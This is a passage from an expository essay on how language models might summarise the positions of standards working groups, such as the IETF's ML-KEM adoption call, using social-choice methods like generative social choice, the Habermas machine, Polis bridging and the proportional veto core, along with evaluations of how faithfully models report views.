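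They therefore define *balanced* justified representation, under which each member has a claim to one statement that captures their whole view well. Members rate statements by how accurately and completely they do this. The definition then assigns every member to one statement on the slate, with *n*/*k* members for each, rounded up or down. The slate passes if some such assignment leaves no group with a justified complaint. A group has one if it contains at least *n*/*k* members and there are a statement *α* and a rating *θ* such that:

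- everyone in the group rates *α* at *θ* or higher, and
- everyone in the group rates their assigned statement below *θ*.

Suppose each of the six opponents rates "do not adopt" 6 out of 6 and "do not mark it as recommended" 3 out of 6. An assignment that gives all six the second statement fails, because they could object by citing the first with *θ* = 6. If we recorded only whether members accept a statement, we would miss this problem, since all six accept both. But even the version with ratings only ensures that at least one of the six gets a statement they rate that highly. A natural stricter version would let a group object whenever all its members prefer one statement to their assigned ones, but Fish and colleagues show that this version is sometimes impossible to satisfy.

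### How a model could write the slate

Generative social choice relies on two kinds of query. A *discriminative* query is a request for the rating a particular member would give a particular statement. A *generative* query is a request for the statement whose *r*-th highest rating among a given set of members is as high as possible, where *r* is a chosen number. When *r* is the size of the set, this makes the lowest rating as high as possible, but when *r* is 1, the statement may suit only one member.

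The process then builds the slate one statement at a time:

1. Ask for the statement whose (*n*/*k*)-th highest rating among the remaining members is as high as possible, and add it to the slate.
2. Use discriminative queries to find the *n*/*k* remaining members who rate it highest, assign them to it and set them aside.
3. Repeat until the slate has *k* statements.

With 30 members and five statements, each round sets aside six people. If the supporters of ML-KEM adoption all rate some statements in favour highly, and the opponents all rate "do not adopt" highly, the first four rounds might set aside 18 supporters and the six opponents, leaving five supporters and Bellebaum. The last statement would be the one whose lowest rating among these six is highest, perhaps a compromise with little content. Its inclusion would not show that six people share that position.

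The proof that the slate provides balanced justified representation is short. Take any group of at least *n*/*k* members who all rate some statement *α* at *θ* or higher, and consider the first round in which the process sets one of them aside. The whole group is still present when that round begins, so the (*n*/*k*)-th highest rating of *α* is at least *θ*. The statement chosen in that round has an (*n*/*k*)-th highest rating at least as high. Since the process sets aside the people who rate the chosen statement highest, the member it takes from the group also rates that statement at *θ* or higher, so the group counts as represented.

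This guarantee covers every possible statement, including ones that nobody wrote, but it assumes that the model answers both kinds of query perfectly and can consider all the members at once. Fish and colleagues prove that, with 100 members and five statements, a process whose generative queries each cover at most 16 members cannot guarantee even ordinary justified representation, however many queries it makes. Each small batch may have a statement that pleases everyone in it and nobody else, and the model may keep returning these instead of one with broad support across batches. A tool that summarises a long thread in small pieces and merges the results runs a similar risk. For very large populations, random samples are enough if people's preferences have some regular structure. A working group with 30 participants can usually avoid the problem by giving the model everybody's position together.

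### The trial on abortion policy

Fish and colleagues tried the method in August 2024 on 100 US residents, chosen to reflect the country's gender balance and 2020 presidential vote. Participants described their views on abortion in their own words and rated five example statements on a seven-point scale from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6). GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since superseded, answered the queries.

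When the researchers withheld one of a participant's ratings and asked the model to predict it, the average error was 0.93 points. The generative query was harder because GPT-4o wrote good statements for a given set of people but was poor at working out which people might agree with each other. So the researchers used a clustering program to find like-minded people, had the model write a statement for each cluster, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

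A new sample of 100 people then rated the five finished statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximise the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". Three of the statements clearly supported abortion rights and one clearly opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but called for it to be legal in cases of special hardship.

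Much of this success came from the model and the favourable assignment. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers in a single prompt and asked for five representative statements, 78 people rated their assigned statement at the top two levels and three rated it below "well". The average rating was 5.15, against 5.31 for the slate from the full process. The slates differed more clearly in the size of the largest group that rated a statement from the other slate "exceptionally" and their own lower, which was nine people for the single-prompt slate and five for the full process. A complaint needs 20 people, so neither slate failed, although this check covered only the ten statements that people had rated.

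The trial therefore gives good evidence that such a slate can suit a population, but less evidence that it accurately reports the views of the people it summarises, because the 100 participants who supplied the views never saw the result. A pollster can reasonably substitute a second sample, but a chair has to get the positions of a working group's particular members right. Many people also hold familiar positions on abortion, the trial's subject, but not on the reuse of key shares. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the method depends on models predicting people's preferences over new statements, and that they seem to do this poorly, especially on contested topics.

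The prompt for writing statements may also remove members' reasons for objecting, which are what a chair most needs. It required the model to include points on which the cluster agreed or probably agreed and to leave out anything a member fundamentally disagreed with. If six members opposed a proposal for three different reasons among them, the model could easily write "do not adopt" and give no reasons.

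Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard called "trust, but verify" for important decisions. Participants vote on the slate alongside statements that other participants wrote, and the group adopts the slate only if none of those statements gives a large enough group a complaint. A group of 30 could manage this, and it would protect them against a model's mistakes, at least where a member had already written a better statement.

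### Imperfect answers and a limit on words

In a sequel, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) drop the assumption of perfect answers and allow for four kinds of error.

| Symbol | What can go wrong | Value with no error |
|---|---|---|
| *β* | A predicted rating is wrong by up to *β* levels | 0 |
| *δ* | Supporters rate the model's statement up to *δ* levels lower than the query asked for | 0 |
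| *γ* | The model's statement has only a fraction *γ* of the support that the best one would have | 1 |
| *μ* | The model does only as well as if it had a fraction *μ* of the permitted length | 1 |

The process still provably satisfies a weaker form of balanced justified representation. The guarantee covers only groups at least 1/(*γμ*) times the usual size, and only against statements that their members rate more than 2*β* + *δ* levels above their assigned ones. No algorithm can improve on the 2*β* + *δ* bound in the worst case.

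These errors compound, so if *γ* and *μ* are both 0.8, a group has to be about 1.56 times the usual size to be guaranteed representation. The quota of six in the ML-KEM example then becomes ten, and the opponents lose their guarantee. Errors in the ratings matter even more. With *β* = 3 on a seven-point scale, no guarantee remains, because two ratings can never differ by more than six levels. *β* has to cover the largest error, so GPT-4o's average error of 0.93 in the abortion trial doesn't establish a guarantee. In simulations, Boehmer and colleagues found much better results than these worst-case limits suggest.

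They also change the limit from a number of statements to a total number of words. A group's share of the words matches its share of the members, so in a 100-word report on the ML-KEM call the six opponents would get 20 words. If they split by reason as in the illustration above, the groups of three, two and one would get ten, six and three words. "Keep the elliptic curve in case ML-KEM is broken" takes nine, "An RFC would look like approval" takes six, and "Violates the charter" takes three. A word limit can therefore make room for reasons that a slate of five would exclude, if they are short enough. But it leaves no room for evidence, such as Bernstein's figures on how many of NIST's candidates had been broken, and a smaller group gets fewer words even though its objection may take just as many to explain.

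Boehmer and colleagues built this process into a tool called PROSE. It needs a text from each person but no ratings, so it suits a mailing list better than the survey in the abortion trial does. They ran it with GPT-4o on three sets of 80 drug reviews, two about birth control and one about an obesity drug, and on comments from 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. The word limit was 160 for the reviews and 164 for the city. The scores run from 1 to 6.

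| Data | PROSE, average score | Best alternative | Single prompt with all the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, ratings evenly spread | 3.42 | 3.14 | 2.76 |
| Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | 3.87 | 3.28 | 3.10 |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 3.20 | 2.75 |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 3.06 |

PROSE had the highest average every time, although its lead over the best alternative on the obesity reviews could be due to chance. The researchers also tested each slate against 100 other statements, taken from PROSE's own runs, to see how many would give a group grounds for complaint. Between 5 and 19 percent did so for PROSE, compared with 13 to 65 percent for the single prompt.

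However, GPT-4o scored the slates, not the reviewers or residents. Its predictions, made with a longer prompt than the one inside PROSE, correlated only weakly with PROSE's own, so at least one set must be a poor guide to what people think. In the obesity data, a prompt containing no reviews scored 3.15, well above the 2.75 for the prompt containing every review. GPT-4o may therefore be giving higher scores to generic statements. The results are a reason to try PROSE on a real working group, with the members doing the scoring.

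The process also takes a lot of time and computation. Each slate took 31 to 65 minutes and 9.6 to 25.4 million input tokens (words or pieces of words). *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise notes that generative queries need many model calls. The process can't give instant answers, but an hour is a tolerable wait for a report that a chair needs once per last call.

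### Selecting members' own words

A summariser can avoid rewriting anyone's position by choosing from statements that members wrote. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares several ways to do this, using discussions on the platform Remesh about the right to protest. The discussions covered six questions, each with 105 to 307 US participants, who wrote an opinion and voted on a few others. The paper focuses on two controversial questions, where five randomly chosen opinions left more than 20 percent of participants without one they accepted.

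They tested these rules, along with random selection:

- *Engagement* picks the opinions with the most approvals.
- *Bridging* picks opinions whose lowest approval rate in any political group is as high as possible.
- *Diversity* tries to leave no opinion far from everything on the slate.
- Two further rules approximate justified representation and its balanced version.
- *DiverseBJR*, the researchers' own rule, adds a preference for avoiding near-duplicates to the balanced version.

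On the controversial questions, engagement left about as many people unrepresented as random selection, or more, and covered the range of opinions worst. The three rules based on justified representation did best on very short slates, and DiverseBJR was usually ahead with two or three opinions. With somewhat longer slates, diversity sometimes represented more people than the two simpler representation rules. Bridging did better than engagement and selected the most widely acceptable opinions, but it requires knowing everyone's political group. In a standards body, someone would first have to decide which interests to bridge.

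This is the best direct evidence that listing the most popular points is a bad way to summarise a divided group briefly, but it has some gaps. Most participants had voted on only a few opinions, so a model filled in the missing votes, although the findings also held on complete votes from a virtual UK citizens' assembly. Nobody tested whether readers of the slates understood the group better. Hafid and colleagues also point out that justified representation, balanced or not, can leave out a novel but very unpopular opinion. They also tried ChatGPT, but it sometimes returned fewer opinions than they had asked for.

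### Reducing many rankings to a few

Sometimes members rank several drafts, and a report has room for only a few typical rankings. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, studied how to reduce *n* rankings to *k* without losing the main patterns. They consider three properties, each of which protects a pattern in proportion to the number of members who share it:

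- *Positional proportionality* preserves how often a draft appears near the top. If half the members put draft A in their top two, about half the rankings in the report should do so.
- *Pairwise proportionality* does the same for comparisons such as "A above B".
- *Proportionality for solid coalitions* protects members who agree on which drafts are best, even if they order those drafts differently.

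For the majority cycle among three drafts (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B), any two of the members' rankings are enough, because together they include all three majority preferences, which no single ranking can do.

Halpern and colleagues prove that positional proportionality and proportionality for solid coalitions are each always achievable, but pairwise proportionality is not. For any report of at least two rankings, and any group with at least two more members than the report has rankings, some combination of preferences makes pairwise proportionality impossible. Such cases may be rare in practice. The researchers' example for reducing four rankings to two uses 24 options, and an exhaustive search found no example with seven or fewer. If the options lie along a single line, such as temperature limits, and each member prefers options closer to their own ideal point, all three properties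 are achievable together.

In practice, the best short list may also contain rankings that no member holds. Halpern and colleagues give a case with four members and six options in which no pair of the members' own rankings achieves any of the three properties. In such a case, a summariser can represent the group well only by inventing rankings. A report can include invented rankings if it labels them as composites, but the statement "some members rank the drafts B, A, C" would be false if nobody does.

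### When one objection should be enough

All these guarantees depend on the size of a group, but a working group's decision may depend on one person's technical point. If a hundred people in Resnick's congestion example support the protocol and three warn against it, the quota for a slate of five statements is 20.6 people. The three would not be guaranteed a statement until the slate reached 35, even though the chair cannot declare rough consensus while their warning is unanswered.

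Stronger or more inclusive versions of justified representation don't solve this. In *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues (2026) argue that a summary meant to show the diversity of views should not give larger groups more places. One condition they study requires that *every* member of a sufficiently large group accepts something on the slate, which is not always possible but often was in their experiments. They also propose "Distinctive Representation", which aims to capture the opinions that set a group apart and might prevent a bland point of agreement from representing the ML-KEM opponents. But a group still needs *n*/*k* members to count. The proportional veto core, which *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) recommends, protects cohesive groups of all sizes, but it applies only to choosing a single statement.

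The argument against quotas is therefore correct for objections. In the thread *WG Adoption Call for ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*, one participant called Bernstein's numbered points fair and wrote that there should be an answer to them "even if there isn't agreement". A report that left them out because too few people shared them would fail the IETF's own test. A report should list objections separately, with no quota or fixed number of places, and include each one once however many people raised it. A hundred recruits who repeat one point would then add only one entry. Somebody still has to decide which objections are the same, and the TLS chairs' three points show how much can be lost at that step.

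Quotas remain useful for the rest of the report, where a chair wants to know what the main camps think, but proportional space is not always the best use of a short text. Most supporters of adopting the ML-KEM draft gave no reasons, yet a proportional slate of five would give them about four statements. A report can instead give opposing views equal space and show how many people hold each, for example by writing "nine members" and "one member" beside them, which adds only four words. This addresses Boehmer and colleagues' argument for proportional space, which is that a slate can mislead if it gives equal space to a view held by nine people and the opposite view held by one.

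A size threshold fits ISO and IEC somewhat better, because sustained opposition there has to come from an important part of the interests concerned. But if only one national body out of thirty represents the makers of a product, the quota counts it as a single member, while the committee's leadership may decide that it represents an important interest. ISO also already lists comments in a table, without a quota.

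## When does a single statement count as common ground?

Chairs often need one sentence about what the members agree on, such as "The group can accept publication if the draft warns against reusing keys." Unlike a slate, which can give each camp its own statement, a single statement has to suit every camp. Readers will assume that the members would accept it, so a summariser needs some test of whether they would.

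### How the Habermas machine writes a statement

The best-known tool for writing such sentences is Google DeepMind's Habermas machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes its two language models, both fine-tuned versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla. One writes candidate statements, and the other predicts how each group member would rank them. The members, usually five, never talk to one another. The steps below follow that paper and the account of the machine's voting in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026).

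1. Each member privately writes 10 to 200 words on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The first model writes 16 candidate statements from all the opinions.
3. The second model predicts each member's ranking of the 16, and the Schulze rule picks a winner from these predictions.
4. The machine repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has four finalists.
5. The members rank the finalists themselves, and the Schulze rule picks the winner.
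6. Each member privately criticises the winner. The machine writes revised statements in the light of the criticisms, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The Schulze rule compares every pair of statements by majority. If one statement beats all the others, it wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the rule compares chains of victories, where a chain is as strong as its narrowest victory. Suppose four members rank three statements A, B, C, three rank them C, A, B, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats B by seven to two, B beats C by six to three, and C beats A by five to four. C's victory over A has a strength of 5, but A also reaches C through B, by victories of 7 and 6, and that chain has a strength of 6. A therefore ranks above C, and it also ranks above B, so it wins. In effect, the rule disregards the narrowest majority here.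 Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze rule because it is independent of clones, meaning that similar candidates do not split the vote.

### What the experiments measured

In the first comparison, one randomly chosen member of each of 75 six-person groups acted as a human mediator and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length.

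A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer than the human mediators' and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Those two questions matter most to a chair, and the human mediators were amateurs, so the 56 percent is not evidence that the machine reports positions more faithfully than a person does.

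The round of criticism helped. In three further sets of groups, totalling 1,692 people, participants chose the revised statement over the first one between 64 and 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it only because it followed extra effort, so the researchers ran another test in which everybody wrote criticisms but the machine received them for only some of the statements. Groups ranked the statements written with the criticisms higher.

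Members' positions also changed. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such convergence. Convergence is a success for a mediator, but a summariser is supposed to report positions without changing them. A chair who used the machine during a last call would get a statement that partly described the machine's own effect on the group.

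To measure minority influence, Tessler and colleagues converted each opinion and group statement into numbers and placed it on a line from "agree" to "disagree". Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, presumably because the minority had objected to the first version. Even so, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

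These weights are averages, so some individual statements may still have ignored the minority. The line also shows only which side a text supports. If half a group wants to publish a draft and the other half objects that it congests the network, a lukewarm "publish with care" could fall exactly in the middle of the line without mentioning congestion.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Levels of endorsement were similar, and on five of nine questions opinion shifted in a consistent direction across the groups, though not on Brexit.

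### Agreement as the goal

Critics have mostly accepted these results and questioned the aim. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers built the machine to produce convergence and then treated convergence as proof that the deliberation had worked. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the process can't end with a finding that members' positions are irreconcilable. He also points out that members can't argue with one another, so the machine takes their preferences as given, whereas deliberation is supposed to let people form and revise them. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that consensus in Habermas's theory is a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not its goal.

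Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this when they suggested that people may endorse a statement because it describes a "settled disagreement" fairly, even if it does not match their own view. That is a reasonable defence of the machine, but it makes the endorsements ambiguous. A member who endorses "Most of us would publish, but some think the method too new" has approved a description of the dispute, while one who endorses "We should publish with a warning" has accepted a proposal. If a chair reports both as common ground, the first member may appear to support publication.

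The machine's designers discuss three further weaknesses in a follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* Apart from preventing exact duplicates, they did nothing to make the candidate statements diverse. If the second model predicts rankings less accurately for some people, such as those who write non-standard English, the simulated election will serve them less well. In groups much larger than five, seeking endorsement might also produce short, bland statements. All three weaknesses would matter in the IETF, where many participants write in a second language and working groups can be large.

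Passing dissent through an AI can also weaken it. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 people in South Korea, in groups of three seniors and one junior who disagreed with them. In one version, an AI paraphrased the junior's private messages and mixed them with its own arguments to hide who had written them. The juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors discounted messages that seemed to come from a machine, so the juniors felt ignored even when the AI had passed on their views.

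### Statements that bridge the camps

Polis, an online platform that Taiwan's government used to consult the public on regulating Uber, looks for common ground among statements that participants wrote. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes how it works. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, reduces the table to a few dimensions that explain most of the variation, and groups people who vote alike. It can then favour statements that every group is likely to approve, which is called bridging-based ranking. Polis also shows where the groups differ, and *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts this with the Habermas machine, which produces a single statement.

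Bridging prevents one large camp from choosing the statement alone, but a statement can rank high with little agreement. In an example from Revel and Pénigaud, 80 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans approve statement A, while 30 and 35 percent approve statement B. B bridges better because its lower approval rate is 30 percent instead of 10, yet most people in each party do not approve it. In a more extreme case with two parties of 100 people, the only statements approved by anyone in both parties are a few that one person from each approves. Those statements would count as bridging, although 198 of the 200 people do not support them.

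In Polis, bridging also protects only the groups that the software finds. If six members oppose a draft but vote with the majority on most other matters, the software may never identify them as a separate group.

### What a minority can block

Chooi and colleagues argue that the Habermas machine's voting rule, the Schulze rule, is wrong for finding common ground because it is majoritarian. If 16 of 30 members rank "Publish the draft unchanged" first, it wins, even if the other 14 rank it last. The minority weights that Tessler and colleagues measured do not prevent this, because they describe what happened on average and do not guarantee anything to any particular group.

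The alternative that Chooi and colleagues recommend is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every possible set of members a power to block that grows with the set's size. Let *n* be the number of members and *T* a set of them. *T* blocks a statement if there is a set of alternatives *S* such that:

- every member of *T* prefers every alternative in *S* to the statement, and
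- *S* makes up a share of all alternatives greater than 1 − |*T*|/*n* + *ε*.

The core consists of the statements that no set of members blocks. In Moulin's original version, *ε* is zero and every alternative counts equally. The approximate version allows a small positive *ε*, which makes blocking harder. It also replaces the count of alternatives with the probability of drawing them from a source, such as a language model, because nobody can list every possible statement.

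Six members out of 30 are a fifth of the group. With *ε* at zero, they block a statement only if all six prefer the same alternatives to it, and those make up more than 80 percent of all alternatives. Six members who dislike a statement equally but would each replace it with something different may therefore be unable to block it. The table shows how many of 100 equally likely alternatives a set of members must jointly prefer to block a statement.

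| Members, out of 30 | With *ε* = 0 | With *ε* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | Cannot block |
| 6 | 81 | 86 |
| 16 | 47 | 52 |
| 30 | 1 | 6 |

The Schulze rule picks "Publish the draft unchanged", but the 14 members who rank it last can block it. They need to prefer only 54 other statements to it, and they prefer all 99. Once *ε* reaches 1/30, no single member can block a statement, because that member would have to prefer at least 100 percent of the statements to it.

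For any positive *ε*, there is always a statement that no group of members can block. Suppose the members take turns striking out their least favourite remaining alternatives, each removing a share (1 − *ε*)/*n* of the original set. A share *ε* is left at the end. For any statement that is left and any group *T*, let *S* be the alternatives that every member of *T* prefers to that statement. Members of *T* struck out only alternatives they liked less than the statement, so they struck out nothing in *S*. Together they removed at least |*T*|/*n* − *ε* of the original set, so *S* can't be larger than 1 − |*T*|/*n* + *ε*, and *T* cannot block the statement.

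A chair should therefore not assume that members agree with a statement in the core. The core contains the statements that no part of the group has a large enough claim to replace, and a group has a core even if its members reject every available statement.

### How many statements and questions it takes

If at least a share *ε* of the alternative statements is in the core, a large enough random sample will probably include one of them. With *ε* at 0.1, the chance that 16 independent draws all miss the core is at most 0.9 to the power of 16, or about 19 percent. With *ε* at 0.05, it takes about 60 draws to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

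Recognising which statement belongs to the core is harder. Chooi and colleagues propose a simple procedure that draws a number of statements, then repeatedly picks a member at random and removes the remaining statement that this member likes least, until one is left. The number of statements and questions needed grows roughly with 1/*ε*², so halving *ε* about quadruples it, but it does not depend on the size of the group. They also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

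For *ε* at 0.05 and a 5 percent risk of failure, the formula in the proof requires about 48,000 statements and almost as many questions. These are worst-case figures, and a group of 30 could avoid sampling its members by asking all of them to rank the same 16 statements. The result would certainly lie in the core for those 16, but the group could not be sure about statements the model never drew.

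### Tests on simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested the idea with 100 artificial voters in each run. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini played people described in invented profiles. It wrote one statement for each person and ranked all 100 statements on each person's behalf. The voting rules used only 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers scored each winner by its critical *ε*, the smallest *ε* at which nobody among all 100 voters could block it, so lower is better.

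A veto-based rule scored 0.0014 or less on average on all six topics. On abortion, the Schulze rule scored 0.0108, and choosing the statement with the most first places scored 0.0865, worse than picking a statement at random. The order was the same in data from real elections. But a score of 0.0108 corresponds to about one voter in a hundred, so the Schulze rule usually did little harm here, and the case against it is based on the harm it can do to a minority.

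The difference was bigger when a language model wrote the common-ground statement itself. The next table gives average scores on abortion for a mixed population and an all-conservative one.

| How the statement was produced | Mixed voters | Conservatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Veto-based rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model, given 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| Model, given 20 statements and the rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
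| Model, given descriptions of 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

The model did well with the mixed voters, but for the conservatives it did worse than chance unless it had descriptions of them. Abortion was the extreme case, but on the other five topics the model that saw 20 statements still scored below 0.04 for conservatives. The researchers had expected a failure of this kind because developers train models to suit the general public. A working group on encryption doesn't represent the general public either, so the position a model produces as a reasonable middle may not match the group's.

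All these voters were simulated, and the same model wrote and ranked the statements. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) provides another reason to repeat the test with people.

### Who supplies the alternatives?

Whether a group can block a statement depends on the share of alternatives it prefers to that statement, so whoever supplies the alternatives partly decides which statements can be blocked. Suppose the members are evenly split between two statements, and the model writes the first 51 percent of the time and the second 49 percent. Supporters of the first can block the second, because they prefer more than half of the alternatives to it. Supporters of the second cannot block the first. The core then contains only the first statement, even though both have equal support.

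Chooi and colleagues present this dependence partly as an advantage. Suppose a model writes a neutral summary 99 times out of 100 and an insult to a minority once. If a slim majority prefers the insult and everyone considers the neutral summaries equally good, the Schulze rule selects the insult. Under the veto core, even a small minority can block the insult, because its members prefer 99 percent of the alternatives.

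The same arithmetic would work against the minority if the model seldom wrote what they wanted. Suppose the six opponents of the ML-KEM draft want to block "Publish the draft unchanged", and nine out of ten of the model's statements are variations on publishing it that they like no better. They would then prefer only a tenth of the alternatives to that statement, and they need to prefer more than 80 percent to block it. A prompt that asked for "constructive ways forward" could easily have this effect, because it would discourage the model from writing "Stop work on the draft".

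Giving every possible text the same weight does not solve the problem either. In one example from Chooi and colleagues, the alternatives are all the numbers from 0 to 1. Of 100 voters, 99 like only 0 and one likes only 1, so almost all the weight falls on numbers that nobody wants. In their tests, the researchers instead drew a voter at random and had the model write a statement from that person's point of view. If a working group of 30 did this, the six opponents would supply a fifth of the alternatives. To block a statement, they would also have to prefer more than three-quarters of the other 24 members' alternatives to it.

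Drawing alternatives from messages instead of members would reward whoever posts most. If the six had written half the messages, they would supply half the alternatives and need to prefer only a little over three-fifths of the rest. In the IETF, recruits would be a problem with either method, since they add both voters and alternatives.

Chooi and colleagues say that the source of alternatives must be broadly acceptable to the voters, and suggest that a sufficiently neutral model might be acceptable. In a standards body, the members should agree on the source before anyone sees the results, and the chair should publish the prompt and the statements drawn. A chair who chose the source afterwards could influence which statement passed without changing any rankings. Drawing the same number of statements from each member is the easiest approach to defend in ISO, where the list of members is fixed.

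### Building the statement word by word

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that a similar problem arises when statements are written. They say the Habermas machine tries to achieve fairness through a vote on finished texts, after a model has already determined which texts can be voted on. Giving the model a broad fairness objective does not help, because how it interprets that objective, makes trade-offs and selects which parts of people's opinions to emphasise remains hidden. In their view, this gives the model a new form of control over the agenda.

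Blair and Larson apply a fairness rule while the text is being written. A language model writes one token at a time, based on the probability it assigns to each possible next token. They prompt the model separately with each member's opinion, so that the probabilities estimate how likely that member would be to continue the text in a given way. A member's score for a statement is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens. The program searches for the statement whose lowest score among the members is as high as possible.

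Suppose the text so far is "Publish the draft" and the next word is either "unchanged" or "with". A supporter's version of the model gives "unchanged" a probability of 0.5 and "with" 0.2, while an opponent's version gives them 0.01 and 0.1. The lower probability is 0.01 for "unchanged" and 0.1 for "with", so "with" looks better, perhaps as the start of "with a warning". Picking the best word at each step can lead to vague text that commits to nothing, so the program either looks four tokens ahead or keeps the four most promising partial statements.

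Blair and Larson compared the methods on three questions from the Habermas machine's data. They measured how unlikely the finished statement is from the viewpoint of the member it suits least, so lower scores are better. The method that keeps four partial statements scored 2.87, and the one that looks ahead scored 4.18. The best of four ordinary samples scored 6.35, a prompted copy of the Habermas machine scored 9.67, and the original machine's statements scored 15.69.

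The comparison is biased towards the new method, because its search optimises nearly the same quantity that the researchers then measure. The original machine's statements also came from a different model. A sentence's likelihood reflects whether a member might have written it, rather than whether they would accept it, and its correlation with the ratings of 42 people was positive but fairly low.

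The method also leaves the model some control over the agenda, because a base model proposes the possible next tokens. The version that looks ahead considered only two at each step. If neither leads to "do not publish", the search cannot find that statement, however much some members want it. The method's advantage is that somebody could inspect the score for each choice.

Blair and Larson prove a fairness guarantee only for a lottery over statements. The lottery's probabilities are chosen to maximise the product of the members' expected scores, so no coalition can do better by using its proportional share of the probability differently. The guarantee doesn't extend to a single statement, which is what a chair has to report. Blair and Larson advise treating the output as material for discussion, not as a binding decision.

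### Blocking by numbers and objecting with reasons

The veto core resembles standards rules in that members cannot block a statement just by disliking it. They must also prefer enough of the alternatives. Nottingham and Resnick's proposal for the IETF similarly lets a chair go ahead over a valid objection if the alternatives are worse. But the chair examines the alternatives themselves, while the core depends only on how many of them the members prefer. A single alternative that repairs a serious flaw with few drawbacks could therefore decide the matter for a chair but would hardly affect the core.

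In Resnick's congestion case, suppose that a hundred people support the protocol and three warn against it. The three can block the statement "Publish the protocol" only if they all prefer more than 97.1 percent of the alternatives to it. If one alternative in twenty is another design that they like no better, they can't block the statement, and it stays in the core even if nobody answers their warning. In the IETF, an unanswered warning would rule out rough consensus.

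In the other case, a hundred recruits outnumber the five experts. The recruits can block "Keep the existing algorithm" if they all prefer just 5 percent of the alternatives to it, although Resnick's chair could still declare rough consensus for it. The core therefore gives the wrong answer for the IETF in both cases. Better predictions of members' rankings would not help, because rankings do not record whether anyone has answered an objection.

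ISO and IEC come closer to the core because they ask whether an important part of the interests concerned sustains its opposition. A committee could give each interest a weight and calculate its blocking power, but the leadership would still have to choose the weights. Rankings also cannot show whether the issue is substantial. The leadership must try to resolve sustained opposition, and the attempt may change the text or the members' minds, whereas the core takes their rankings as final.

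W3C's definition of consensus is further from the core, since one person's sustained objection can prevent consensus. Under the core, a lone objector among 30 members could block a statement only if they ranked it below more than 96.7 percent of the alternatives, whatever their reason for objecting.

The core is more useful for checking a sentence that is presented as everyone's position. If a summary includes the sentence "The group can accept publication with a warning", and six of the 30 members would all prefer the same 85 percent of the other candidate sentences to it, the chair has good reason to withdraw it. If nobody can block the sentence, the chair still has to ask the members whether they accept it.

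## How faithfully do language models report people's positions in tests?

Few chairs can ask thirty members to check every sentence of a report, so its accuracy depends largely on the model's interpretation of their positions. Most tests use public opinion, because researchers can easily recruit thousands of people to write opinions and judge summaries. A few use comments on US regulations, which are closer to standards work.

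### Three thousand opinions on ten questions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and five were open, such as how AI had changed the participant's life. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and three other models wrote 750 summaries of batches of these opinions.

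The researchers then recruited another 4,500 people to judge the summaries. Each of them first wrote down their own view of the question and then rated one summary from 1 to 5 on four scales:

- *Representativeness*: how well it reflected the rater's own view.
- *Informativeness*: how much useful information it gave.
- *Neutrality*: whether it presented the issue in a balanced way.
- *Policy approval*: whether the rater would approve of policymakers using it.

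They also compared it with a second summary on the same scales.

The raters wrote down their own positions first, so they could check the summary against a position it had not influenced. But the models had summarised other people's opinions, so a rater with a rare view might not find it in the summary because nobody in the batch held it. The ratings are therefore only indirect evidence that a summary was faithful to its input, as in the generative social choice trial on abortion.

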